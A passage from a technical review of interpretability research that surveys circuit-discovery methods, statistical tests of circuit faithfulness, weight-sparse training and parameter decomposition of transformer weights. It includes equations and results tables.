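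$$\mathrm{in}_i = \sum_{j \text{ before } i}\big(z_{ji}\,y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\big)$$

Here $y_j$ is component $j$'s output inside the masked model, $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $z_{ji}$ is the mask value for the edge from $j$ to $i$. The token embeddings count as the first entry in the list. If every mask value is 1, the sum is the usual residual stream and the model behaves normally. The method's main drawback is that the list takes much more memory than a running sum.

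The weights stay frozen, and the mask values follow the hard concrete distribution that Louizos and colleagues introduced. Training minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{model}}\,\|\,p_{\text{circuit}}\big) + \lambda_1(t - s) + \lambda_2(t - s)^2$$

where $s$ is the share of edges removed and $t$ is a target for that share. In subnetwork probing, the researcher sets the price of keeping a part. Here training adjusts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ as well, raising the price while the circuit is larger than the target. The target itself starts at zero and rises over most of the run.

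Edge masks alone tended to leave too many edges, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a second mask with one value per component. An edge stays in the circuit only if its own mask and the mask of the component it comes from are both 1, so training can remove all of a component's outgoing edges at once. At the end, they round every mask value to 0 or 1.

They compared the method with ACDC and edge attribution patching on four tasks in GPT-2 small, using separate prompts for finding and testing the circuits. Earlier studies had used the same prompts for both. On two simple tasks, including the indirect object task with only one sentence template, the three methods did about equally well unless the circuits were very small. The differences were much larger on a version of the indirect object task with 30 templates. The table shows the KL divergence between the full model and circuits that kept 3.4%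 of the edges, where lower is better.

| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 (5.2 hours) | 0.88 (11.3 hours) | Too slow |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 (21 seconds) | 3.66 (43 seconds) | 3.78 (3.4 hours) |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 (46 minutes) | 0.22 (49 minutes) | 0.20 (51 minutes) |

Choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of about 0.69, so only Edge Pruning found a useful circuit of this size. More data did not help edge attribution patching, which suggests that the problem was inaccurate estimates rather than too small a sample.

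Edge Pruning has some advantage in this comparison because it trains on the measure in the table. But it also found circuits with larger logit or probability differences on all four tasks, so the result doesn't depend on that measure alone. The comparison did not include EAP-IG, which appeared at about the same time. Edge Pruning, using zeros as replacement values, also perfectly recovered the circuits in the two tiny transformers with known algorithms that Conmy and colleagues had used.

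The largest model the researchers tried was CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters and about 3.9 million edges. Its task was to evaluate expressions such as "(True or False) and False". The researchers looked for two circuits, one for prompts with only an instruction and one for prompts with three worked examples. Each run took around 35 hours on 32 H100 graphics processors.

| Edges kept | Correct with an instruction (%) | Correct with worked examples (%) |
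|---|---|---|
| All 3,872,820 | 82.0 | 89.3 |
| 1,041, found with an instruction | 79.3 | 74.5 |
| 1,464, found with worked examples | 75.8 | 87.3 |
| The 653 in both circuits | 72.5 | 68.3 |

Two random circuits of these sizes would share less than one edge on average, so the overlap is good evidence that the model uses much of the same machinery for both prompts. The first circuit was only 2.7 points less accurate than the full model, but it gave a different answer on 10% of prompts. If both always answered "True" or "False", the model alone must have been right on about 6% of prompts, and the circuit alone on about 4%.

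A circuit of a thousand edges is also hard to interpret, and Bhaskar and colleagues worked out only a small part of this one. Head 8.16 attends from "and" or "or" to the token before it. Head 10.24 attends from the second operand back to the operator and reads what head 8.16 wrote there. Together, the two heads may compute the value of the expression.

### Pruning learned features

Researchers can also prune features learned by a separate network, instead of heads or the edges between them. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) does this with cross-layer transcoders. A cross-layer transcoder learns to reproduce the output of MLP blocks using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature can write to several later layers. There are too many features to interpret them all, so PIE prunes first and interprets only those that remain.

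Their basic score is attribution patching applied to a feature. It multiplies the difference in the feature's activation between the clean and corrupted prompts by the vector it writes and by the gradient where it writes. Like every score for single parts, it can miss features that matter only together. To find these, the researchers take features just below the cut-off and measure their synergy with some of the features already chosen:

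$$\mathrm{Syn}(a, b) = M(\{a, b\}) - M(\{a\}) - M(\{b\})$$

$M$ is how much of the metric a set of features recovers. For an AND gate, neither feature recovers anything alone and the pair recovers everything, so the synergy is 1. For an OR gate, it is −1. The researchers raise a feature's score when its synergy is positive and ignore negative values.

The tests used Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, with 50 to 800 features per prompt. With 50 features on the indirect object task, adding synergy lowered the KL divergence from 1.33 to 1.22 in Llama and from 0.91 to 0.82 in Gemma. With 200 features, it made no difference on this task. Even the better 50-feature circuits recovered only 30% of the logit difference in Llama and 34% in Gemma.

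### Statistical tests for a circuit

A faithfulness score means little without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three informal requirements for an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher. The test allows the probability to differ from one half by up to 0.1.
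- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of the rest of the model should have no statistical relation to the performance of the full model.
- Minimality: every edge should matter. To decide what counts as mattering, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing an edge from one of those. An edge in the circuit fails if removing it doesn't do clearly more than removing one of the random additions.

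The tests covered the two tiny transformers with known algorithms and four circuits that earlier researchers had found in trained models, including the induction circuit, which continues repeated text.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both known algorithms | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
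| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test, and the two that passed at least one came from much smaller models. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the indirect object circuit without much effect on faithfulness. Researchers had used these circuits as the correct answer when comparing ACDC with other methods, so some edges they counted as misses may not have belonged in the circuits.

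The equivalence test considers only whether the circuit's or the model's score is higher on each prompt. A circuit that falls very slightly short of the model on every prompt therefore fails, while one that scores far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the other half passes. The equivalence and independence tests also assume that a circuit is ideal until the data show otherwise, so they may pass a bad circuit when there are few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

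They also devised looser tests that compare a circuit with random ones, and the circuits did much better on these. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Even a random selection that large usually misses some edge that the task needs. The circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, although they include unnecessary edges and omit some that contribute.

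In tests of necessity with corrupted replacement values, removing the whole model did less damage to greater-than and indirect object identification than removing the circuit alone. This did not happen with zeros, so it seems to come from the replacement values. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found more generally that seemingly minor changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the model can greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score. They argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task the circuit must perform, so the score reflects the experiment as well as the circuit.

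### A common benchmark

Results are hard to compare across papers when each paper chooses its own tasks, ablation and circuit size. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixed these choices for four tasks and five models. One part of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for finding a given intermediate variable in a model's activations.

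For circuits, the benchmark measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes, on a scale where 0 is the fully ablated model and 1 is the full model. It then computes two scores, which separate aims that earlier comparisons had often mixed. The first is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, which rewards methods whose small circuits already include the parts that help. The second is the area between that curve and 1, which is smaller when circuits behave more like the full model. A circuit that reaches 1.3 because it leaves out heads that oppose the right answer improves the first score but worsens the second.

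*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that attribution methods and learned masks did best at finding circuits, and that a version of EAP-IG that blends the inputs had the best average score. For intermediate variables, the best method used supervision to learn which subspace of the activations to swap. This is much like the causal abstraction analysis that Lepori and colleagues compared with circuit probing. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons.

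A method can do well on this benchmark by choosing good sets of edges and still misjudge how much each part of the model matters alone. GIM (2026), one of the newer methods, changes how gradients pass through the model and aims for faithfulness at the level of edges. When Zhang and Wang compared its scores for single heads with the true effects of patching, it was less accurate than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

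### Planting the answer

Nobody knows which weights in a trained model hold a given piece of information, so researchers often check one method for finding them against another. *LACUNA* (2026), a test of methods for making models forget, calls this circular, because agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is right. One alternative is to put the information in known weights and see whether a method can find it.

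Chang and colleagues built two benchmarks for methods that locate memorised text, according to *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024). In INJ, they trained only a small, chosen set of weights to memorise a new sequence, then tested whether each method could find those weights. In DEL, they removed the neurons that a method identified for text the model had already memorised, then checked whether the model forgot that text and nothing else.

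The two benchmarks gave similar rankings. Integrated gradients did well on both, and so did two methods adapted from pruning, one of which trains a hard concrete mask. This is some of the most direct evidence that learned masks can find where information is stored, at least when it is in one place. But on DEL, every method had trouble erasing the target text without damaging other memorised text. The neurons they found tended to contribute to several memorised sequences, much as Bayazit and colleagues found when they masked neurons to suppress facts.

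Planted information may be easier to find than information a model has learned in the usual way. *LACUNA* notes that Chang and colleagues chose whole neurons and updated their weights without also training on general text. It instead chooses individual parameters to hold the information before the model sees the data. A method that can't find planted information is unlikely to find information learned in ordinary training. Finding planted information is weaker evidence that a method works on ordinary information, since nothing in ordinary training confines a memory to a well-defined set of weights.

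### Several circuits for one task

The main dispute about circuits concerns what to conclude when a search produces different ones. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with 12 random seeds on each of three tasks in GPT-2 small. The circuits were almost equally faithful each time, but they did not contain the same edges:

| Task | KL divergence over 12 runs | IoU between pairs of circuits |
|---|---|---|
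| Indirect object | 0.27–0.31 | 0.52–0.64 |
| Greater-than | 0.03–0.05 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Gendered pronoun | 0.05–0.07 | 0.42–0.50 |

Random circuits of these sizes would have an IoU of about 0.01, so the searches agree far more than chance would predict, and far more than the masks for facts did (IoU of about 0.04). Even so, two circuits for the same task typically differ in a third to a half of the edges found in either. Gradient-based scores also varied greatly from one sample of prompts to another in a study by Méloux and colleagues (2025), cited in "Many Circuits, One Mechanism".

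A second study by Méloux and colleagues (2025), "Everything, Everywhere, All at Once", is strong evidence that such differences don't come only from flaws in the search that a better algorithm or more data would fix. As the first section noted, the researchers checked every candidate in very small networks, and several circuits still passed. Several interpretations of what the parts of a circuit compute also passed the usual tests, as did several ways of matching an algorithm to the network's activations. On this view, the tests are too weak to identify a single explanation, and a researcher who reports one has stopped at the first that passed. How far this applies to large models is less clear, since the study had to use tiny ones.

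*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), accepts that there are many circuits but disputes what follows from that. The researchers used a copying task in which the model has to continue a sequence such as A B C D … A B C with D. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token occurs in the training data, and added a fifth condition that sampled tokens according to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 circuits.

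The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger. A researcher who compared only their edges would probably conclude that the model copies rare and common tokens in different ways. Three further results contradict this:

- Edges that appeared only in one band's circuit also improved performance on the other bands.
- The edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters.
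- Swapping internal activations between prompts from different bands left the behaviour intact, so the model seems to represent rare and common tokens in the same way at those points.

Repeated runs on the same band also gave different circuits that worked equally well. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable circuits each time. At an OR gate, for example, a slight difference in the prompts can determine which input ACDC keeps.

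This negative result is informative only if the test can detect real differences, so the researchers also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy its answer from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. Direct ablations showed that six of the trained models used different components for the two rules, and the procedure that had produced the negative result found differences in both structure and function. In the Pythia models, this procedure could reliably detect an accuracy advantage as small as about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it might have missed smaller differences. It also could not detect differences between token positions or between features inside one component. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results but did not repeat every test.

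Many studies test a circuit by keeping all the outgoing edges of every component in it, including edges the search didn't select. If the search selected 2 of a head's 50 outgoing edges, the test still keeps the other 48. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. The extra edges make poor circuits look good, and they make circuits with different selected edges nearly the same when tested.

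The two sides partly agree, since both imply that passing a faithfulness test isn't enough to make a circuit "the" circuit for a task. Bayat Makou and colleagues add that two different circuits aren't evidence of two mechanisms until each has been tested on the other's prompts. But their results don't settle the other problem Méloux and colleagues raised, because even a core that every search finds could fit more than one account of what it computes.

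Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This removes edges chosen by chance, but it could also remove something the model needs. If the circuit needs one of three interchangeable edges and each appears in a third of the runs, the rule drops all three. The shared edges did so well in the larger Pythia models that this can't have happened much there, but a researcher should test the combined circuit again before relying on it.

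## Making individual weights readable: sparse training and parameter decomposition (2025–2026)

The circuits in the previous section consist mostly of heads, MLP blocks and the connections between them, and researchers still have to work out what each of these does. Individual weights are a finer unit, but in ordinary models they rarely have a single role because of superposition. Researchers developed two approaches to this problem in 2025. One is to train models with so few nonzero weights that each can have a clear role. The other is to keep a trained model unchanged and express its weights as a sum of simpler parts.

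### Training with few weights

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. Every entry still received a gradient, so a zeroed weight could become nonzero again if a later step made it large enough. They reduced the number of nonzero weights gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. They also zeroed about three quarters of the activations.

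Sparse training limits the number of nonzero weights while the model is learning, whereas pruning usually removes weights from a model that has already learned to use all of them. A neuron that can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream can't easily spread one concept over many entries.

The researchers then looked for circuits in 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable is a set or a string. For each task, they froze the model and learned a mask over its units, as in subnetwork probing, with a penalty on the number of units kept. The units were single neurons, single entries of a head's query, key or value vectors, and single entries of the vectors that a block reads from or writes to the residual stream.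 An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two of these units.

Each dropped unit was replaced with its average over the training text. Early experiments used corrupted prompts, which made good scores easier to reach but gave incomplete circuits. In the task about sets and strings, the circuits missed the part that copies the variable's name, because the name is the same in both prompts of a pair.

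On average, circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss, when both had to reach the same accuracy on the task. Some of this difference comes from how edges are defined. If a circuit contains ten entries of the stream and ten neurons that read them, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model may have only a handful. But a researcher would have to explain each of those edges, so having fewer is a real advantage. The circuits were also necessary, since removing them and keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance.

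### A circuit with nine connections

Gao and colleagues explained the string-closing circuit completely. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The opening token is a bracket followed by either a double or a single quotation mark, and the model has to choose the matching closing token. It works as follows:

1. In the first layer's MLP block, one neuron is positive on both opening tokens, so it detects that a string has opened. Another is positive on the double mark and negative on the single one, so it records the type.
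2. A head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key. At the last token, the head's query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the token that opened the string.
3. The same head uses the type as its value. It therefore copies a positive number to the last token after a double mark and a negative number after a single one, which raises the score of the matching closing token.

To check that the query is constant, the researchers fixed it at one value on all kinds of training text. This raised the model's loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. The two neurons, the key and the value have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Because there are so few connections, the researchers think someone might be able to find this circuit by reading the weights, without starting from a task. However, some of its nodes also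 respond to other things elsewhere in the training text.

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. This explanation predicts two mistakes. Unmatched open brackets in a comment before the list should raise the average and make a flat list look nested. A very long nested list should look flat, because two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The model made both mistakes, and dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Predicting errors on new inputs is stronger evidence for an explanation than a good faithfulness score on the prompts used to find the circuit.

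The researchers interpreted only three circuits, choosing ones that looked simple. Each took about a day of work, including removing leftover nodes by hand. Even the simplified bracket circuit involves channels with 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without knowing the task.

### What sparse training costs

At a fixed total size, a model with fewer nonzero weights has smaller circuits but predicts text less well. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better. However, Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors get most of their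 speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models of this kind to ever match the most capable dense ones.

They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate the residual stream of one model into that of the other before every attention and MLP block. For part of the training, they ran the first layers of one model, translated the result, and ran the remaining layers of the other. They trained this combined model to match the dense model's predictions, which pushes each sparse layer to do the same job as the corresponding dense layer.

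In a test on four-layer models, researchers changed the sparse model's entry for quotation mark type from double to single. When they used the bridges to apply this change to the dense model, its probability of producing a single closing mark rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make a line that begins with "return" look like one that begins with "while", had a weaker effect. These edits show that the bridges can carry a concept from one model to the other, but not that the dense model computes its answer with a circuit like the sparse model's.

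### Can one weight be explained?

The circuits above explain weights by their role in a chosen task, and the same weights might do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single MLP weights on text similar to the training data. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short programs, each a guess at the positions where the weight matters, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a word".

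To score a guess, they restored the zeroed weight only at the positions the program picked out, then only at all the other positions. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the model's loss by 0.010. If restoring it at the chosen positions reduces the rise to 0.001, the guess recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it at the other positions reduces the rise only to 0.008, those positions account for 20%. The score is the smaller of 90% and 100% − 20%, which is 80%. A weight counted as interpretable if its best guess scored at least 75% and picked out no more than half of all positions.

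They tested four models: Gao and colleagues' sparse code model; a sparse model and a dense model with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories; and Pythia-70M, an ordinary language model. The table gives the share of each model's nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Same text as the guesses (%) | New text (%) | Reliably, over ten new samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
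| Stories, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Stories, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two story models give the fairest comparison, and there sparse training raised the reliable share about sixfold. The table also shows how easily this kind of test can flatter a model. On the original text, 12% of Pythia's weights seemed to have a simple explanation, but almost none of the explanations held up reliably. (The paper's abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, which does not match any of the columns.)

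Most nonzero weights failed the test even in sparse models. Among the weights with the largest effect on the loss, about a quarter passed. A weight that passes has a short description of when it matters, but not of what it contributes to the computation. The test also removes one weight at a time, so it would miss a weight that another can replace.

### Fewer links between tokens

Sparse weights limit which components can communicate, whatever the prompt. Attention adds another set of connections, between token positions, which change with every prompt. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, reduced these instead. They added a gate $G_{ij}$ to each link, so that a head computes

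$$h_i = W_O\sum_j G_{ij}\,A_{ij}\,W_V x_j, \qquad P(G_{ij}=1)=\sigma(q_i^T k_j)$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the head's query and key vectors. A closed gate blocks the link entirely, whereas ordinary attention always lets a little information through. Starting from a pretrained model, they continued training to minimise the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a target. As in Edge Pruning, the training adjusted the price of a connection automatically.

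GPT-2 small kept 0.22% of its attention edges, far fewer than one per token in each head, and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, compared with 3.48 for the original model, and 2.29 for OLMo, compared with 2.25. On a task that required copying a sequence of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 heads in the original. Across all tasks and both models, circuits in the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer attention edges.

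This takes far less compute than training a sparse model from scratch, and it works on a much larger model. But the weight matrices remain dense, so a circuit with few heads can still contain heads that are hard to explain. The extra training also changes the model, so the original may not use the same small circuit even if the two models make similar predictions.

### Rewriting weights as a sum of parts

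Parameter decomposition leaves the trained model unchanged and looks for simpler weight matrices that add up to the original ones. Braun and colleagues proposed the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in early 2025. They wanted each part to be as simple as possible and each input to need as few parts as possible. The method used gradients to estimate which parts mattered most for an input, kept a fixed number of them, and trained those to reproduce the network's output.

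In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) explain why the earlier method was impractical. Each part was as large as the whole network, so 100 parts took 100 times as much memory. The researcher also had to choose in advance how many parts an input would need, and the gradient estimates were often poor. Their stochastic version instead splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix is the product of a column $u$ and a row $v^T$, and its output is $u$ multiplied by the dot product of $v$ and the input.

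A small example shows why such parts can be easier to read than weights:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix} = P + Q, \qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Input | Output of the full matrix | P alone | Q alone | Full matrix without its top-right weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (3, 4) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | (3, −2) |

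Both inputs use all four weights, and removing any one weight changes both outputs, so a mask over single weights can't separate what the matrix does for one input from what it does for the other. But the first input needs only P and the second needs only Q, while an input such as (1, 0) needs both.

Many other pairs add up to the matrix. For example, one part could hold the top row and the other the bottom row. Both would be rank-one, but each of the two inputs in the table would need both parts. The preference for few parts per input therefore favours P and Q.

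An ordinary mask over weights is a special case of this scheme. It splits the matrix into four rank-one parts with one nonzero entry each, and multiplies each part by the same 0 or 1 for every input. Parameter decomposition learns the parts, and it lets the mask depend on the input and the token position. The masked matrix is

$$W'(x)=\sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^T, \qquad m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c$$

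where $g_c(x)$ is the causal importance of part $c$ for input $x$, between 0 and 1, and $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the importance is 1, the mask value is always 1. If it is 0, the mask value can be anything from 0 to 1. Small networks, trained along with the parts, predict the importance of each part for each input. Training requires the masked model to reproduce the original output and penalises high importance values.

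This test is stricter than an ordinary mask search, which switches off all the dropped parts together and so checks only one combination. Here the output has to stay the same whether each unneeded part is on, off or partly on. In the example, Q passes the test on the input (1, 1) because it contributes nothing there, whatever its mask value.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested the stochastic method on small artificial networks whose mechanisms they already knew. It recovered those mechanisms in every network, including two that the attribution-based method could hardly handle.

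### Why random removal is not enough

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added a search for the worst possible masks and called the result adversarial parameter decomposition. For example, suppose 100 parts judged unneeded each affect an output score, half by +0.1 and half by −0.1, so their effects cancel. If the mask values are random, the total is still usually within about 0.6 of zero, so random tests will seldom find a problem. But a mask that keeps all the positive parts and drops all the negative ones shifts the score by 5. The model depends on the balance between these parts, so calling them unneeded is misleading.

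The new method uses gradient ascent to search for masks of the unneeded parts that make the output as wrong as possible, then trains the decomposition to keep the output accurate under those masks. It still uses random masks as well. Another new loss term discourages parts that many inputs need, because a rank-one matrix can combine unrelated functions. In some earlier decompositions, for example, a part had one role when the input pointed along $v$ and another when it pointed the opposite way.

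A decomposition could pass a weak test by having a separate part for every training example. Each part would reproduce the right output on its own example, and one extra part, never marked as needed, would make the parts add up to the network's original weights. This decomposition would be a lookup table with no relation to how the network works. It would fail a stricter test in which masks also switch on parts that belong to other examples.

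The same requirement would let researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the output on one prompt and another set explains the output on a second, keeping both sets should reproduce both outputs. Researchers could then, in principle, build up from explanations of single prompts to an explanation of the whole model, though Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for that.

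### Ten thousand parts of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. They made 38,912 parts available for the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, but the decomposition used only about 10,000. On average, each token position needed 205 of those 10,000, or 2.1%. When they repeated the decomposition with half to four times as many parts available, the number in use hardly changed. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their available features, often by splitting a general feature into narrower ones.

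The decomposed model's loss was 2.72 with all parts present, almost the same as the original's 2.71. It was 2.84 with random masks and between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the needed parts, depending on the cut-off for "needed". The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after only 12% of its training, so the needed parts alone lack much of what it learned later.

Protection against worst-case masks was also limited. The table shows how far the output moved from the original as the search for harmful masks ran longer.

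| Steps in the search for the worst mask | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A long enough search can ruin the output using only parts that the decomposition marks as unneeded. Bushnaq and colleagues argue against aiming for complete protection from such a search, because unused parts always produce some noise, which a search with enough freedom can combine into a large error. They have no principled way to decide how much protection is enough.

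Many parts had a recognisable role. One part of a query matrix responded to "is" and similar verbs and interacted with a part of the key matrix that responded to "it". Other parts responded to punctuation or to words such as "and" and "or". The parts of the query and key matrices usually spanned several attention heads. In layer 1, one query part and one key part together made several heads attend to the preceding few tokens, and removing the query part reduced this attention across the layer. A search that treats each head as a unit would find several heads with similar behaviour, but not the mechanism they share.

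The same paper has an awkward result for circuit discovery with ordinary masks. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the parts responsible, once with an ordinary mask and once with a mask that had to withstand worst-case changes to the other parts:

| Circuit | Probability of "her": other parts off | Other parts at random strengths | Other parts at worst-case strengths |
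|---|---|---|---|
| 6 parts, from an ordinary mask | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 parts, from worst-case masks | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit is easy to read. One route carries the information that a princess is female to the next position, and another detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. The circuit also predicts "her" after "The lady lost". It does very well on the usual test, and with everything else turned off, it gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does. The full model must therefore contain parts that favour other words, so studying the six parts alone explains little about how the full model predicts "her".

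Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that this problem affects a large share of the research on subnetworks, but their evidence comes from only a few prompts in one small model. A circuit that fails the worst-case test can still be useful, because the test includes combinations of parts that never occur when the model runs normally. But researchers can't conclude from a small sufficient circuit that the rest of the model is irrelevant. Even the 150-part circuit was missing something, since the probability of "her" fell below its original value under worst-case masks.

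### An edit by hand

If a part has one role, changing it should change one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". They could not simply tie "o" to the colon, because colons mostly occur in other contexts. But they found a part in the layer 2 MLP block that was active on the first character of an emoticon and hardly anywhere else. They left its read direction $v$ unchanged and replaced its write direction $u$ with one that raises the score of "o":

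$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \left(u + \alpha\,\frac{u_{\text{o}}}{\lVert u_{\text{o}}\rVert}\right)v^T$$

Here $u_{\text{o}}$ is the direction that the output layer associates with "o", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The new direction has a minus sign because $v^Tx$ is negative on emoticons for this part, so the two signs cancel.

The edit worked, with some side effects. The researchers also trained a small addition to the same matrix to produce the same behaviour. With 10 training examples, the trained addition did less damage than the manual edit to text near the emoticon but more damage to text in general. With 947 examples, it did less damage to both, so training was the more practical way to edit the model when there was enough data. The researchers had also chosen emoticons because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to them. The manual edit is still good evidence that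 the description of what this part does is correct, because it changed the behaviour without training on any examples of the new one.

### Larger models

The adversarial method judges parts mainly by their effect on the model's final output, and in a deep model that signal has to pass back through many layers. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, instead train the parts to reproduce the output of the matrix they belong to. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition, also ties each part to a feature in the residual stream, much like a feature from a sparse autoencoder. The output of a matrix for input $x$ becomes

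$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c^T x)\,u_c$$

where $g_c$ is 1 if feature $c$ is active at that token and 0 otherwise. The features also have to reconstruct the activations they come from, which ties each part to information that the model represents.

They compared this with the adversarial method on one matrix in each of three models. To measure how coherent the parts were, they gave a language model four passages that activated a part and one that activated a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They also removed the parts most responsible for a chosen feature and measured how well the damage stayed confined to that feature, compared with removing random parts.

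| Model | Odd one out: activation-supported (%) | Odd one out: adversarial (%) | Precision of removal relative to random: activation-supported | Precision of removal relative to random: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68 | 37 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62 | 20 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57 | 22 | 6.7 | 0.9 |

On the two larger models, the adversarial method's parts could be recognised only at or barely above chance. A transcoder that the researchers reinterpreted as a parameter decomposition did about as well as their own method on Qwen's odd-one-out test (60%), so tying parts to activations seems to matter more than the exact design.

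The gain in readability came with weaker guarantees. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai dropped the requirements that the parts sum to the weights and that the model withstand the removal of unneeded parts in any combination, because enforcing them had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. Recognisable parts that reproduce a matrix's output could still be a convenient description rather than the model's own mechanism. The results for Qwen-3-8B also cover only one attention matrix.

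They decomposed only one model in full, GPT-2 small, splitting 72 matrices into 442,368 parts. In the Mary-and-John circuit, they found parts inside the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. For example, head 8.6 helps keep the model from choosing the repeated name. Removing one query part and one key part from its weights suppressed most of the attention that does this. Other parts were less specific than expected, such as one that responded to the token after any name, not just after "John".

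A simpler approach is to factor the weight matrices directly. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each matrix $W$ by a product $AB$, where $A$ and $B$ are both mostly zeros. They choose the factors to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert hW - hAB\rVert^2$$

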